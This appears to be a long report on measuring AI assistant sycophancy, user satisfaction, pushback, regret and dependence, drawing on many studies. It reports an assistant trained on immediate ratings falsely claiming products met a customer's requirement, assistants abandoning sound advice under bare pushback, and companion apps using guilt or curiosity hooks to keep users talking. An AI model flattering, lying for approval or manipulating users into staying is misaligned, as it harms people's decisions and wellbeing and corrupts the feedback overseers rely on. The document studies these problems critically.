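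Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of the versions. They rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and also rated it lower for respect and trust. Participants' confidence in their opinion dropped in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the objective version added the most text, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

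The accuracy-approval gap compares a model's reliability on a factual test with its user ratings, all collected at one time, so it is different from the approval gap. The people in the study never saw the test, so they did not knowingly choose a less accurate assistant. The instructions changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to agree, and Naveed and Fain cannot tell which one people disliked.

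The experiments on personal conflicts by Cheng and colleagues also measured willingness to repair the relationship, which is closer to a consequence than a rating is. In two experiments, participants read a reply about an imagined dilemma, and in the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat. Participants in the chat and in one of the imagined dilemmas rated the endorsing replies higher in quality and reported 6 to 8% more trust in the assistant's competence and 6 to 9% more in its integrity. Endorsing replies reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 10% in the live chat and by 21 and 28% in the imagined dilemmas. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsing one.

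Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgment. A warning label would therefore lower the ratings without removing the harm.

The two sets of results are more consistent than they first appear. Naveed and Fain found no reward for extra flattery, since neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline. Cheng and colleagues did find a reward for flattery, but they compared endorsement with disapproval, and had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They set their sycophantic chatbot to endorse users about as often as commercial products do. In both cases, the clearest effect is a penalty for disagreeing. A company whose assistant already agrees a great deal may gain little approval by making it more flattering, but it can expect to lose some by making it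 franker, so immediate ratings would tend to discourage that change.

### When users learn the outcome

All of those ratings came right after the conversation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people rate the same help before and after they learned how it turned out. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to directly measuring the gap between immediate ratings and later satisfaction.

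Researchers trained two versions of a small open model, Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants. One learned from feedback that simulated customers gave at the end of the conversation. The other learned from feedback they gave after seeing the result of the purchase, which a language model simulated. The researchers call the second method hindsight simulation.

The reasoning behind it is simple. At the end of a conversation a customer can only rate what they expect to happen. In simplified form, the immediate rating reflects

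Σₛ b(s) · U(s),

where s runs over the possible facts, U(s) is how good the purchase would be if s were true, and b(s) is the probability the customer now gives to s. The later rating reflects U(s*), where s* is the actual fact. An assistant can raise the first quantity by changing b, without making the purchase any better.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a purchase is worth 1 if the set has it and −1 if it doesn't. None of the sets has it. If the assistant falsely says that one does, and the customer is 90% convinced, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but it is actually worth −1. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, which scores 0 both immediately and later. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the lie, and the trained model did tell customers that sets met the 8K requirement when none did.

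Liang and colleagues tested the two versions on 200 participants in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement to meet, questioned one of the assistants, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers could keep the product or return it.

| Feedback used in training | Rating at once | Rating after outcome | True value of decision | Regret |
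|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The true value is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. Regret is measured by returns.

The two assistants are practically tied on immediate ratings. In rating points instead of shares, the gap is 1.09 for the first and −0.02 for the second. Among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, those who gave higher immediate ratings had also made better decisions. There was no significant relationship among users of the other assistant. Training on immediate ratings may therefore make them useless for identifying which users a model has served well.

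This method suits a shop because the requirement was explicit, a single hidden fact determined whether it was met, and participants learned that fact within the same session. It would be harder to apply to advice about a marriage, which has none of these features.

### Three weeks after real advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial closer to ordinary life, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, under one of eight sets of instructions. A control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they felt.

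Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. They followed it in more than 60% of cases even when the stakes were high. Immediately after the conversation, their well-being was slightly lower than that of people who had talked about hobbies, but there was no difference at the follow-up.

The trial shows that later satisfaction is hard to interpret without a control group. At the follow-up, people who had taken the assistant's advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The difference was just as large in the control group, where the advice concerned hobbies. Without that comparison, a company might conclude that its advice worked. People who follow advice may be more motivated in general, or more inclined to say that things went well. Similarly, around 6 to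 8% of participants showed a clinically meaningful worsening in depression or anxiety scores, which could look alarming on its own, but the rate was about the same in every group, including the one that discussed hobbies.

The trial does not show that flattery is harmless, because it did not assign participants to a sycophantic assistant, it filtered out potentially harmful replies, and each person had only one conversation. Overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed the advice. An exploratory analysis linked flattery to a greater tendency to follow the advice, but a person's character could explain both the flattery and the tendency.

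### Collecting a later judgment

The simplest way to collect later satisfaction is a delayed prompt. A week after a conversation, the app reminds the user of their question and asks whether they would want the same kind of answer again. The delay is hard to choose, because a week is far too long for a recipe and too short for a career change. Most conversations also have no consequences worth asking about. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) put the share of conversations seeking personal guidance at roughly 6%. If the gap between immediate ratings and later satisfaction grew by 12 points only in those conversations, it would grow by just 0.7 points overall. A company therefore needs to aim its prompts at conversations where someone was deciding what to do.

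Follow-up interviews give more detail. Anthropic proposes interviewing people who have asked Claude for guidance, because transcripts don't show whether Claude changed their minds or whom they would have asked instead. Interviewers can ask both questions directly, but people can only guess what they would have thought or done without Claude, and some will soften their criticism because they like the product.

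A company can also wait for users to return to the same topic. Someone who asked how to confront a landlord may come back to report that it went badly, without being surveyed. This costs little, but the company has to link a person's conversations, and if the user doesn't return, the dispute may be over or the user may have given up on the assistant. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically. But the assistant that gave the advice would then also word the question about it, and a flattering assistant might well word it in a way that invites a favorable answer.

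Three kinds of error affect all of these methods. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable after learning what it was. A user whose new employer goes bankrupt may decide that the assistant should have seen it coming, even if it described the risk fairly. A company can limit this bias by asking users at the start how likely they think the plan is to work, and showing them their answer later.

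Luck also distorts later ratings, because good advice can end badly and reckless advice can turn out well. Most of this averages out over thousands of unrelated decisions, but not when the outcomes all depend on the same event. In a rising market, for example, an assistant that endorsed every user's share purchases would get excellent later ratings, and one that urged caution would look timid.

Both errors shrink when a company compares two models over the same period, because they affect each model's users in broadly similar ways. The comparison does not correct for beliefs that the assistant has changed, because users of a more persuasive model will rely more on its account of events when they judge the outcome. Someone whom the assistant has convinced that their sister is manipulative may count the end of that relationship as a success. Even mild influence can go unnoticed. In *Commercial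 Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book under several conditions, some of which involved persuasion by a chatbot. Their confidence that the book suited them was high in every condition and did not differ significantly between conditions.

With a model of this kind, the approval gap is too small where manipulation succeeds most. Questions about events help somewhat, because the answer to "Are you still in touch with your sister?" depends less on the assistant's interpretation than the answer to "Was the advice good?" But the company must then decide whether losing touch was a bad result, and the user may have had good reasons for it.

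### Whether people may prefer to be pleased

A defender of immediate ratings can reply that adults are entitled to want support. A person whose father has just died may not want a balanced assessment of how they handled the funeral. People also have good reasons to defer to others, such as doctors and lawyers. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself, and say the high ratings in their data could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. On this view, a company that overrides its users' ratings for their own good is being paternalistic.

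There is evidence that some people know what they are choosing when they prefer sycophantic AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. When people could choose between styles of response, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. *Tailored to you* (2026) also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

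But the same preference can harm users' relationships with other people, and ratings of the assistant would not measure that harm. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic assistant became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they grew less satisfied with their real social interactions.

Not everyone who receives flattery recognises it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective" or "fair". They seem to have believed they were getting an impartial opinion, rather than knowingly choosing comfort over candour.

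The approval gap addresses part of this disagreement without paternalism because it relies on the user's own later judgment. The gap widens when someone who wanted an honest view of their business plan learns, after borrowing money, that the praise was empty, but not when someone who wanted comfort is still glad of it a week later. A company could distinguish these cases more clearly by asking users at the start whether they want support or an assessment, and asking later whether they got it.

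## Pushback, corrections and regret inside conversations

Many users show what they thought of an answer by what they do next, so a company doesn't always have to ask them. They rephrase the question, correct a mistake, complain, say thanks or leave. Researchers call these reactions implicit feedback because users didn't enter them as ratings.

### How software finds feedback in ordinary messages

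Researchers usually give a language model the conversation and have it label each user message after the first. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses six labels: praise, a rephrased request, a complaint, a complaint with a correction, a request for something missing, and no feedback. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as feedback because it implies that the first plot fell short.

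Other schemes rely on more inference. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of software developers' prompts, counts a smooth move to the next step as satisfaction. It also treats an apology from the assistant as strong evidence that the user had just expressed dissatisfaction. This is a problem for studying sycophancy, because an assistant that apologises at the slightest doubt will make its users look less satisfied than they are. *WildFeedback* (2024) lists gratitude, learning something new and following the assistant's suggestions as signs of satisfaction, so sending a cruel message that the assistant drafted would count as one too.

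Abandonment is the hardest reaction to interpret, because people stop typing both when they have what they needed and when they give up. It is also common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort user messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In conversations with more than one turn, 27% of user messages were opening requests, or about 3.7 user messages per conversation. If each message gets one reply, about 27% of replies in these conversations have no next user message to analyse. In single-turn conversations, this is true of every reply.

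The remaining user messages included new requests (40% of the total), further attempts at the same request (31%) and praise (1.25%). Most of the further attempts contained some feedback, though often only a clarification.

Dissatisfaction is much easier to detect when people have been told to express it. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) reports that, among such users, also giving a classifier the user's next message raised its balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on satisfied and dissatisfied cases) from about 75% to 95%. For users of a public chatbot, who did not have to explain what was wrong, the next message raised a related score only from 65 to 71 out of 100.

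*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for detecting user dissatisfaction against users' own reports. The data contained 824 user messages from 107 English conversations with ChatGPT, and 17.8% of the messages followed a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying. The researchers scored each method by its precision, the share of flagged messages that did follow such a reply, averaged over strict and lenient settings. Random guessing would score 17.8%. Given only the user's message, the methods scored between 19% and 33%, with GPT-5.1 at about 26%, so most of the messages they flagged were false alarms.

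One user received an explanation of a search function and then pasted in a line of code. GPT-based models given both messages misclassified the change of subject as displeasure. Another user asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop, got one, and typed "SHORTER". That user was dissatisfied, and the software detected this more easily when it compared the message with the user's previous one.

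### Why the feedback is noisy, and what it still reveals

Liu and colleagues hand-labelled about 100 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection gathered through Chatbot Arena. Later in conversations, more than half of user messages were feedback, nearly all of it negative. Two annotators agreed fairly well on whether messages were positive, negative or neither, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

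Praise was a poor guide to quality. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found users praising models for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, many were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise as encouragement. A company that trained on this praise would reward answers it wanted to prevent.

Complaints were more useful, but not consistently. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticised, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained two small models on the results. On a test of short questions, training on the rewrites that used the complaint improved scores in three of four comparisons and made no real difference in the other. On longer tasks taken from real users, it lowered scores in all four. This may be because the longer requests were already clear, so a model trained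 to guess at unspoken wishes followed them less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem lies largely in how researchers judge the rewritten answers. They took 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations and asked models to improve the criticised answers with and without seeing the feedback. A larger model resolved the complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. A smaller model did so in 53% of cases with the feedback and 26% without it.

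The researchers looked at cases where only the version written with feedback had resolved the complaint, and asked a strong model which version was better. It chose the version that resolved the complaint 34% of the time for the larger model's rewrites and 54% for the smaller model's. A user who has run the code, or who knows the brother being discussed, can notice a fault that a model grading the transcript misses, which is a reason to keep collecting pushback even where automated grading is cheap.

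But these results do not show that the complaining users were right. In real conversations, "resolved" meant that the new answer addressed the feedback, so giving in to a mistaken complaint could count as a success. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the model that judged this (a kappa of 0.24). A parallel test gives firmer evidence because the researchers planted the errors themselves, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive users into one that deletes all users. In that test, agreement was 0.81, and feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%.

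Much feedback also concerns only the person giving it. A model judged that 47.9% of the real examples should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest included requests like making a pasta recipe vegan, which are little evidence of whether the original recipe was good.

### How OpenAI inferred satisfaction

OpenAI has applied the next-message method on a far larger scale. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed consumer conversations with an automated pipeline. Co-author David Deming, an economist, wrote in his newsletter, forklightning, that GPT-5 classified single messages and could see the ten messages before each one. According to Solveo's summary of the paper, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, the main sample took one message from each of 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. The classifier labelled interactions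 good, bad or unknown based on the user's follow-up message.

Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one in July 2025, but in the WildChat analysis, renewed attempts outnumbered praise by 25 to one. The users, models and definitions all differed. For example, a request for a small change can count as a renewed attempt even when the answer wasn't bad. The satisfaction ratio is therefore hard to interpret until the company publishes its labelling rules.

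OpenAI published its prompts and tested them on 149 WildChat conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique with the same title as OpenAI's paper, points out that human annotators agreed on interaction quality with a kappa of only 0.13. If people barely agree on which interactions went well, the level of the ratio is hard to interpret. Changes in the ratio, measured with the same prompt, are more informative, but the ratio can also rise because an assistant becomes more agreeable.

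The ratio will tend to be highest where users are least able to check the answer, as the breakdown by topic illustrates. It was above seven for self-expression (which includes talk about relationships and personal reflection), compared with 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia. A user whose program crashes learns of the assistant's mistake within seconds, while a user who gets a wrong guess about why a friend has gone quiet may never find out. ChatGPT may also simply be better at conversation than at making images.

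### What pushback can mean

Users push back when the assistant makes a mistake and when it tells them something true that they did not want to hear, so a count of pushback includes both.

For a study of personal guidance, Anthropic sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from separate users, and picked out roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

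Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic attributes this to Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic, which makes it harder to stay neutral under pressure and with only one side of the story.

That is plausible, but part of the difference may come from the grading. One criterion was whether the assistant kept its position when challenged, and an assistant can fail that only if the user pushes back. Long conversations also give users more chances to object and the assistant more chances to flatter, so length alone could explain the link between pushback and sycophancy. The amount of pushback also explains little of the high rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance. If pushback adds nine percentage points to the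 risk of sycophancy, then six points more pushback adds only about half a point to the overall rate, while the gap between relationships and guidance in general is 16 points.

By the same figures, a search for pushback would miss most sycophantic conversations. If about 16% of guidance conversations contain pushback, those conversations account for only about a quarter of the sycophantic ones (0.16 × 18% is 2.9% of all guidance conversations, against 0.84 × 9%, or 7.6%, for the rest). In the disempowerment study, Sharma and colleagues similarly found that users rarely pushed back in conversations where they handed their moral judgments to Claude.

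Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups each study about 250,000 conversations from its usage data. In early results, one of them, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, found that people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed and to seem satisfied when it simply helped. The result doesn't show which came first, or who was right. But if honest disagreement provokes pushback, a company that sets out to reduce pushback may end up with an assistant that disagrees less.

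Even pushback over a real misunderstanding need not be a bad sign. A Stanford University group in the same programme found that friction between people and Claude was common and often productive, because it led people to clarify what they wanted and stay engaged with the problem.

### Measuring reversals

What happens after pushback is more informative than the pushback itself. The sequence to look for is one where the assistant gives a sound answer, the user objects without new evidence, the assistant reverses its answer, and the user approves.

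Suppose Priya is buying a 90-year-old house and asks an AI assistant whether she can skip the £700 structural survey. The description she pastes in mentions a crack above the bay window, so the assistant advises her to pay for the survey. She replies that the assistant is being negative and that she has a good feeling about the place. The assistant then says that she knows the house best and should trust her instincts, and she thanks it, saying that this is exactly what she needed.

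Nothing about the crack has changed. A satisfaction classifier would record a bad interaction followed by a good one, which looks like a successful recovery. If Priya had instead replied that an engineer had inspected the crack last month and found it harmless, the same change of advice could have been reasonable.

To tell these cases apart, a company can use facets that ask whether the first answer was sound, whether the user disputed it, whether the objection contained a new fact or argument, whether the assistant's conclusion changed, and how the user reacted. It can then calculate

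reversal rate = sound answers abandoned after pushback without new evidence ÷ all sound answers that met pushback without new evidence.

In an invented sample of 10,000 conversations, 1,500 contain pushback:

| First answer | User's objection | Conversations | Assistant changed its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No new evidence | 600 | 150 |
| Sound | New evidence | 300 | 240 |
| Wrong | Any | 600 | 480 |

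The reversal rate is 150 ÷ 600, or 25%. Dividing all 870 changes by all 1,500 conversations would give 58%, but most of those changes were reasonable. The bottom row is needed because an assistant that never changed its answer would have a reversal rate of zero but would also never correct its own errors. This assistant corrects its errors 80% of the time.

Now suppose users approve after 120 of the 150 reversals (80%), but after only 180 of the 450 conversations in which the assistant held its position (40%). Training on approval would then favour giving in. The full sequence of pushback, reversal and approval occurs in 120 conversations, or 1.2% of the sample. This figure shows how common the pattern is, but the reversal rate is needed to show how the assistant behaves under pressure.

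The grader's hardest task is judging whether the first answer was sound. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model acting as judge recognised the corrected answer 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the fault unaided, but 72% when it had needed feedback. A grader that misses the same faults as the assistant will mistake some justified corrections for surrender. If it judged 100 bad first answers to be sound, and the assistant had rightly corrected 80 of them after bare complaints, the measured rate would rise from 25% to 33%.

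Pushback can also add new details without adding much new evidence. One form of pushback Anthropic identified is a flood of one-sided detail. If someone adds ten more stories about an inconsiderate partner, each story is new, but the assistant still hasn't heard from the partner. In one case, a person asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flip-flopped when they pushed back. The later Opus 4.7 treated these as two questions, saying that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A grader that recorded only "changed" or "unchanged" would not capture that distinction.

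The reversal rate could fall while sycophancy rose, because an assistant that flatters from the first reply never has to reverse itself. If a new model immediately told Priya to trust her instincts, she would have nothing to dispute, and the conversation would be excluded from the rate. A company therefore also needs to report how often first answers are sycophantic, or compare models by replaying the same conversations.

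### Regret

A regret marker is wording that shows the user wishes they had not followed the assistant, such as "I regretted it instantly" or "you made me do stupid things". The disempowerment study's 0.018% rate of actual action distortion (95% confidence interval 0.016% to 0.021%) is based on signs of this kind. That is about 270 of 1.5 million conversations, or about 2% of the number graded as having moderate or severe potential for action distortion.

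How far this understates the true rate depends on how many people return to the same conversation to say what went wrong. Roughly,

observed rate = true rate × share who come back and say so × share the grader recognises.

If one person in ten came back and the grader recognised four in five of those cases, an observed rate of 0.018% would mean a true rate of about 0.23%. Both shares are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones. The search also covered only conversations already graded moderate or severe, so it could not find regret over advice that had looked harmless.

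False positives, however, could inflate the count. If the grader wrongly flagged regret in 1% of the 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, about 130 cases would be false, nearly half the total. People can also regret following sound advice that turned out badly. People probably come to regret acting on Claude's help at least as often as the figure suggests, but Claude may have been at fault less often.

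Regret is an even weaker signal of false beliefs, because most of the users in the study who had adopted one still held it. They wrote things like "this makes so much sense" and "thank you for saving the day Claude", which would probably count as learning and gratitude under the *WildFeedback* scheme. A rise in regret markers after an update is therefore a reason to investigate, but a fall could mean either that the advice improved or that the assistant became more convincing.

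## Dependence and retention

Many users never rate an answer, dispute it or say they regret it, but they all leave a record of when they used the assistant and for how long. Companies watch this record closely, and OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update partly because of frequent return visits.

Retention is the share of users who return after a set time. Dependence is use that continues because the person struggles to do without the assistant, not because it helps them. Retention can be high for either reason.

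### What the usual measures count

Thirty-day retention is the share of new users who use the assistant again exactly 30 days later, such as those who start on 1 March and return on 31 March. One-day and seven-day retention work the same way. Some companies count a return on any later day, which gives a higher figure, so retention figures are comparable only if companies use the same rule. The other common measures are totals, and each can rise for good or bad reasons.

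| Measure | Why it rises when the assistant helps | Why it rises with dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Return after 1, 7 or 30 days | The last answer was useful and a new task has come up | The person feels uneasy without it |
| Days active per month | It has become part of someone's work or study | The person checks in compulsively |
| Session length | A hard problem takes many steps | The person finds it hard to stop |
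| Night-time use | A new parent needs an answer at 3 a.m. | The person gives up sleep to keep talking |
| Share of all use by the heaviest 1% | A few people have found demanding uses for it | A few people have lost control of their use |

These measures can also fall for good reasons. An assistant that repairs a spreadsheet in one reply instead of six will shorten the session.

Longer sessions and higher return rates can indicate both a better product and a greater risk. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) reports that people spend less time per session on romantic and sexual companion sites, and return to them less, than on companion sites that also offer coaching and personal support. The paper suggests that the products may not yet be good enough to meet demand, and warns that time and return rates would rise as they improve, which would be worrying for children.

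### How an average hides the heaviest users

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, and a company compares their use before and after an update. These numbers are invented.

| Group | Users | Minutes per day before | Minutes per day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 900 | 5 | 4 |
| Regular | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Heavy | 10 | 120 | 210 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Average use has not changed, but ten people have gone from two hours a day to three and a half. Retention may not change either, because those ten were already coming back every day.

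The share of use by the heaviest 1% of users rises from 16% to 28%, but that share can rise even if nobody uses the assistant more. If the update had cut light users' time to two minutes and left everyone else's unchanged, the share would have risen to 25%. A company therefore needs to look at the heavy users' hours as well as their share.

It also needs to follow the same ten people. If it picks the ten heaviest users again each month, newcomers can replace people who have stopped. If it picks them on a single busy day, their use will probably fall afterwards whatever the company does.

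### The OpenAI and MIT studies

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, is the largest study to look at heavy users. It combined platform data, a survey and a randomised trial.

For the platform data, the researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a group of "power users" and kept them in it for the rest of the study. Automated classifiers then labelled more than 3 million conversations, from power users and a random comparison group, for emotional cues such as seeking support or expressing affection.

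Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never. In the top tenth for a given classifier, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. When the researchers followed individuals over time, the rate of emotional cues stayed level or fell for most but rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell from the data whether the model had caused the rise or something had happened in those people's lives.

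The survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. On average, power users answered much like the other respondents, though they were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. The sample was limited because people chose whether to answer and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started out on phones. The similar averages contrast with the counts for each person, which showed a small number of very emotional users.

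*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days; 981 finished. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

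Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. Those who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with less contact with other people, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores.

That finding is weak evidence about cause, because nobody assigned people to use ChatGPT more or less. Heavy use may have left less time for friends, but people with fewer social contacts at the start also went on to use it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). A break-up halfway through the month could have increased both loneliness and use. The link was also modest, since time spent had a correlation of −0.22 with the change in socialising and so accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't show how the same month would have gone without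 one.

The randomised part is more informative about cause. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text, so the product's design changed how long people used it. Yet for a given amount of use, people with either voice reported less emotional dependence than people with text. This comparison is less secure than the first because it adjusts for time spent, which the versions had affected.

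According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the study gave the safety researchers the idea of reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea stalled until reports of severe effects on users emerged months later. The sceptics were right that the trial had not shown heavy use to be harmful, but OpenAI could have got better evidence by trying the reminders on a random sample of heavy users.

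### Wanting more while liking less

Hours of use alone may not distinguish help from dependence, so a company needs to combine them with another measure, such as users' stated satisfaction. Use that grows while satisfaction falls is a promising sign of dependence. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction a person can want something more without liking it more.

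*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with chatbots. The researchers made five versions of an open model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by adjusting its internal activity rather than its instructions. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

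In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But sadness at the end of conversations, the study's main measure of wanting, rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with the warmer versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access. The warm versions did not detectably improve emotional or social health compared with the cold ones.

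The researchers then sorted participants by their individual trends:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting did not rise** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less fit the pattern of dependence. Ordinary fluctuations in people's answers will produce this pattern in some of them, so the figure is not a prevalence rate for addiction. The comparison between randomised groups is firmer evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about personal and emotional matters, there was about one more for every 11 people.

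The trial fixed how often people talked to the assistant, so it could measure how much they wanted to talk to it but not whether their use became hard to control. A company can see a person's use grow but rarely knows whether they still enjoy it. It could ask a random sample of users the same short question about enjoyment every month, then count those whose hours rise as their answers get worse. Thumbs-up clicks would be a poor substitute, because few people click often enough to show a trend.

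### Trying to stop

Trying and failing to use an assistant less is stronger evidence of dependence than heavy use alone. *Frictionless Love* (2026) looked for accounts of this in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. It adapted six components of behavioural addiction, including repeated failure to quit and anxiety after quitting. Posts can show that people have these experiences but not how common they are, because people who use a companion contentedly or quit easily have less reason to post.

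A company can directly observe signs that users are trying to stop or cut back. Users delete the app and reinstall it, cancel a subscription and renew it days later, set a time limit and override it, or ask the assistant how to use it less. Each has innocent explanations, such as a new phone or a missed payment, so repeated attempts by the same person are better evidence than a single one.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies appealed to guilt about leaving so soon, and others hinted at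 something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being, never used such tactics.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then randomly varied its reply. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds after a neutral farewell, compared with 3.6 messages and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity explained much of this effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after other tactics, but enjoyment explained none of them. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

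These tactics lengthen sessions without making users happier. Complaints would not reliably expose them. People stayed longest when the companion hinted at something it had not told them, but only 4% of those who replied to the hint reacted negatively, compared with 33% when the companion pretended to grab them by the arm. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app. A company might therefore see longer sessions within days and lower retention only later.

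A simple way to measure this is to count the messages that follow a user's first goodbye and check what the assistant said in between. De Freitas and colleagues detected goodbyes with a list of 60 expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found goodbyes in 12 to 23% of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of the longest conversations in some of those collections. This measure would miss users who close the app without saying goodbye. The 37.4% figure also covers only companion apps, not general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude.

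### Limits, outages and lost companions

An outage cuts off all users at a time nobody chose, and the same product usually returns afterwards, so it offers a brief test of how people cope without it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at a Reddit community for users of the companion app CharacterAI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes significant spikes in negative posts during outages, with some people reporting symptoms of withdrawal or changes in their behaviour.

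People complain when any service goes down, so a spike in complaints alone is weak evidence of dependence. Users' descriptions of withdrawal are stronger evidence, but they come only from people who chose to post. A company could count how many of all the affected users try to reconnect every few minutes for hours, or afterwards use the assistant far more than they would need to make up for what they missed. It could then compare these users with people who lost access to a version used mainly for work.

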